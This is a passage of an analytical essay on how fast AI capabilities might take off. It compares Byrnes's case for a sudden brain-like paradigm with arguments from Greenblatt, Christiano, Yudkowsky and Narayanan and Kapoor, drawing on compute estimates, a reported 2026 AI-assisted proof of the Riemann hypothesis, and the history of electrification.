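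He also guesses that training this AI would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. One commenter on the article puts the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that price, the training run would cost roughly $13,000.

An AI with a simple core could still need a lot of further work, so Byrnes also argues from how the new AI would learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to make AlphaZero as good as a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human. He expects the same of brain-like AI, because any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Its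 developers would therefore have to overcome all such obstacles before it impressed anyone. After that, they could make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

Finally, Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slower progress to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the missing tricks, and those papers would be much easier to use once someone understood the main idea. Unlike the model of returns to research described earlier, his argument does not depend on AI speeding up its own research.

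One objection is that the core may not be missing. A commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rival designs for language models match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. But those designs all learn from the same kind of text in much the same way, so they are a weak test of whether something very different would do better.

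The estimate of 30 person-years also depends on the starting point. Byrnes counts from when the new AI does something impressive that language models can't do. He agrees that getting there will be hard, and notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not been enough so far. A late starting point makes any engineering phase look short. Even extreme-ultraviolet lithography took only five years if we count from the first light source bright enough for a factory.

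This starting point also gets later as language models improve. A new paradigm has to do more before it impresses anyone, so less remains to be done between that moment and superintelligence. Byrnes could therefore be right about the 30 person-years even if the engineering takes decades from the first working demonstration.

### A weaker version first

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers rarely start with the most efficient version of anything. He expects someone to train a less efficient version on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and he thinks that version could already automate large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine it with language models, so its benefits would add to the existing trend and might not break it.

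He names compute efficiency as the bottleneck. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would take a little over six years if efficiency improved 3× a year, the top of the range that most studies find for language models. A young field could well move faster, especially if AI was already doing some of the research.

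Greenblatt also doubts that an AI with a simple core would need little engineering. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers still needed many years to get from that core to today's models.

Greenblatt and Byrnes read the history of game-playing programs differently. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, an early version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best. The total compute used in the run less than tripled over that period, which supports Byrnes's view. Greenblatt warns that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He adds that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

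He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

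How long that would take depends on how much compute the new AI needs at first. If the first impressive version needs only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a 40,000-fold increase brings it to about 10²⁷ FLOP, not far beyond the largest training runs so far, and its developers could rent existing data centres. If the first version already needs the largest clusters, they will have to wait for more chips and better methods. Much of the dispute is therefore about how inefficient the first useful version will be, which nobody can measure before the discovery.

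Greenblatt also thinks that developers would give the new AI a large amount of human text to imitate, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes replies that this would probably do more harm than good. A person who hears an unfamiliar remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to make the same remark in the same situation. He compares language models to earlier Go programs, which played quite well before AlphaGo's different method overtook them. Greenblatt points out that if the comparison holds, language models would do a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrived.

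Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution can only keep changes that are useful when they appear. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, then an AI with ten of them should already be useful, and the other ten might each be hard to find. A reply compares copying the brain to rebuilding a modern steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines from simpler machines that worked, but a copy of a finished engine, built part by part, may not move until the last part is in place. So the brain's gradual evolution does not guarantee gradual progress for people who copy it.

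Christiano had made the general case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will itself transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

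Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage before he and Christiano debated it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly objects that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but they haven't got 10 percent of the way to the Moon. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ, but thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can add many abilities at once.

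Christiano's reply is a good reason to expect useful early versions, but we can't infer from it how useful they will be. He himself gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The two sides also disagree less about timing than they seem to. Greenblatt expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. They differ more about what happens beforehand. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, possibly before anyone has released a product based on the new method.

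Events since 2025 fit Greenblatt's order better, though only within the current paradigm. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already speeding up work on their successors. No new paradigm has overtaken language models, so nobody can yet test Byrnes's claim directly.

### Fast ceilings and long tails

An older question about machine learning underlies this dispute, and Byrnes discusses it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Once people start working on a problem, do they soon get close to the best efficiency that their hardware and data allow, or do they face a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude?

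Byrnes generally holds the first view and associates it with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano imagined giving 20 good graduate students from 1990 the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, but none of the AI methods. He thought it plausible that they could nearly match the best systems of 2017 in three years. That is 60 person-years, close to Byrnes's figure for a new paradigm.

Yet Christiano expects gradual progress, while Byrnes expects a sudden jump. If a field always works near its ceiling, its performance can rise only as fast as the ceiling does. Christiano thinks the ceiling rises mainly because of better hardware and more data, which come fairly steadily. Byrnes agrees that this is true within one paradigm, but he thinks a different paradigm could have a much higher ceiling on the same hardware.

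Suppose the new ceiling is 1,000 times higher and researchers can get close to it within a year of finding the main idea. Performance then rises a thousandfold in that year on the same chips. Researchers approach the ceiling just as quickly in the earlier case, but there the result is steady progress rather than a jump.

They therefore disagree about whether a ceiling that high could go unnoticed. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because many people are looking for better methods, and someone would probably find a crude version early, when it was only slightly better than the alternatives. He has guessed that about a tenth of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, counted in doublings, comes from big jumps. His graduate students would also have to find the main ideas themselves, so he does not make Byrnes's exception for paradigms that are hard to discover.

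Greenblatt's position is closer to the second view, since he expects a new paradigm to start far below its ceiling and approach it slowly.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the view that a new kind of AI would approach its ceiling quickly, because he finds less than a tenfold improvement in the core training method since the transformer. The Chinchilla correction, which he counts separately, also partly fits his view. The mistake it corrected lasted two years, but it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

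In image recognition, by contrast, the 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet looks more like a long tail of improvements. Byrnes mentions this research as a possible counterexample that he had not checked. He also leaves reasoning models out of his tenfold figure because he does not think their gains are really efficiency gains, and counting them would make the tail longer.

Neither record measures how much work the gains took. A tenfold improvement could have taken 50 person-years or 50,000, and only the first would support an estimate like Byrnes's. Companies do not publish these figures. Much of their researchers' effort also goes into keeping ever larger clusters working, which a small team with a few chips could skip.

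The same evidence can support opposite conclusions about the speed of takeoff. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* took the small gains from better methods as a sign that AI research on a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of improvements, making takeoff slower. Byrnes thought they suggested that a new paradigm would need little engineering, making takeoff faster. Both inferences are reasonable, because the reader was asking how far language models can improve themselves, while Byrnes was asking what happens after something replaces them.

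In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that if language models do have a long tail of improvements, it comes from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. He may be right, but then slow progress in language models could not count against his view, so their history is a poor test of it. He agrees that such analogies are not strong evidence either way.

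### An idea that resisted search

One objection to Byrnes is that if a far better paradigm existed, someone would have found it by now. He conceded that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive many years later than they could have. One of his answers was to point to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He suggested that the proof might be elegant, and he was not sure that even billions of dollars would have been enough to find it.

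On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

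*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he bet most of this first version was unnecessary. Five days after he published it, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published the core of the proof in six pages.

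Byrnes's example therefore supports the view that failing to find a simple core of intelligence is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since an idea that fits in six pages escaped some of the world's best mathematicians for 167 years. But the two attempts to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. A simple idea can need a lot of supporting work, as Greenblatt said of language models.

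The proof counts against what Byrnes wrote about language models. In 2025 he expected them to remain helpful tools, like search engines and programming software, and never to become independent researchers. He also thought that because they learned by imitating people, they would naturally level off at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to improve them much beyond that.

By contrast, in the announcement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and made a choice central to the argument that he thinks will astonish other mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that an AI proof of a weaker result in October had used many familiar ideas,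 but that this proof looked completely different at first glance.

Byrnes's larger claim still stands, because he was asking for more than a proof. His test in 2025 was whether an AI could found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He has since stressed the ability to keep building new concepts on top of one another for years without fresh human data. Six weeks of work with an expert mathematician does not demonstrate that ability, though it does show that any limit lies well beyond where many people would have put it in 2025.

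If language models can help find a new paradigm and then engineer it, person-years also become a poor guide to calendar time. A million AI researchers working at human speed would do a million person-years of work in a year, so even the figure Byrnes attributes to AI 2027 could fit into a short period. Lean can check a proof automatically, but testing a new training method means training models, so the AI researchers would need enough chips for their experiments. When Epoch AI asked leading models to invent such a method, they fell far short of the human result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* warns that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

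The timing surprised almost everyone. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. That is a good reason not to rely on anyone's date for a new paradigm, including Byrnes's 2025 guess that one was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### From a working method to wide use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first. They expect product development and adoption to take decades, partly because developers can learn some things only from real-world use. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience on a few roads before they could safely expand to more.

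Their main historical example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production. But an owner whose old factory still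 worked had little reason to tear it down, and managers and workers had to learn new ways of organising production.

If AI is similar, the research that Byrnes and Greenblatt argue about is a small part of the work that would remain after a discovery. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently general AI would not need a separate development project for each use. A person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning the human brain. An AI that learned this way could move into a new job without engineers to adapt it.

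This reply is strong for products but weaker for adoption. Factory workers in 1900 could learn new jobs, but electrification still took about 40 years, in large part because factories had to change their buildings, equipment and organisation. A very capable AI might plan such changes faster, but it would still have to wait for construction, permits and customers.

Adoption in 2025 and 2026 was very uneven. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue, only about 0.1% of world output. AI has had no large effect so far on employment or output across the economy as a whole, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

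Some kinds of work changed much faster. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. In mathematics, people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November, according to the Hindustan Times. Programmers and mathematicians had no factories to rebuild, and they could often check the results quickly. AI research is partly like this, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow it down.

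Slow adoption may even make a sudden change more likely. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that regulation and habit will keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, so growth will stay close to normal until an AI is powerful enough to get around those barriers. He would therefore expect the economy to have hardly changed before a sudden takeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same if no takeoff is ever going to happen. Four years of growth at 19 percent would be much more informative, because Christiano predicts it and the other two views do not.
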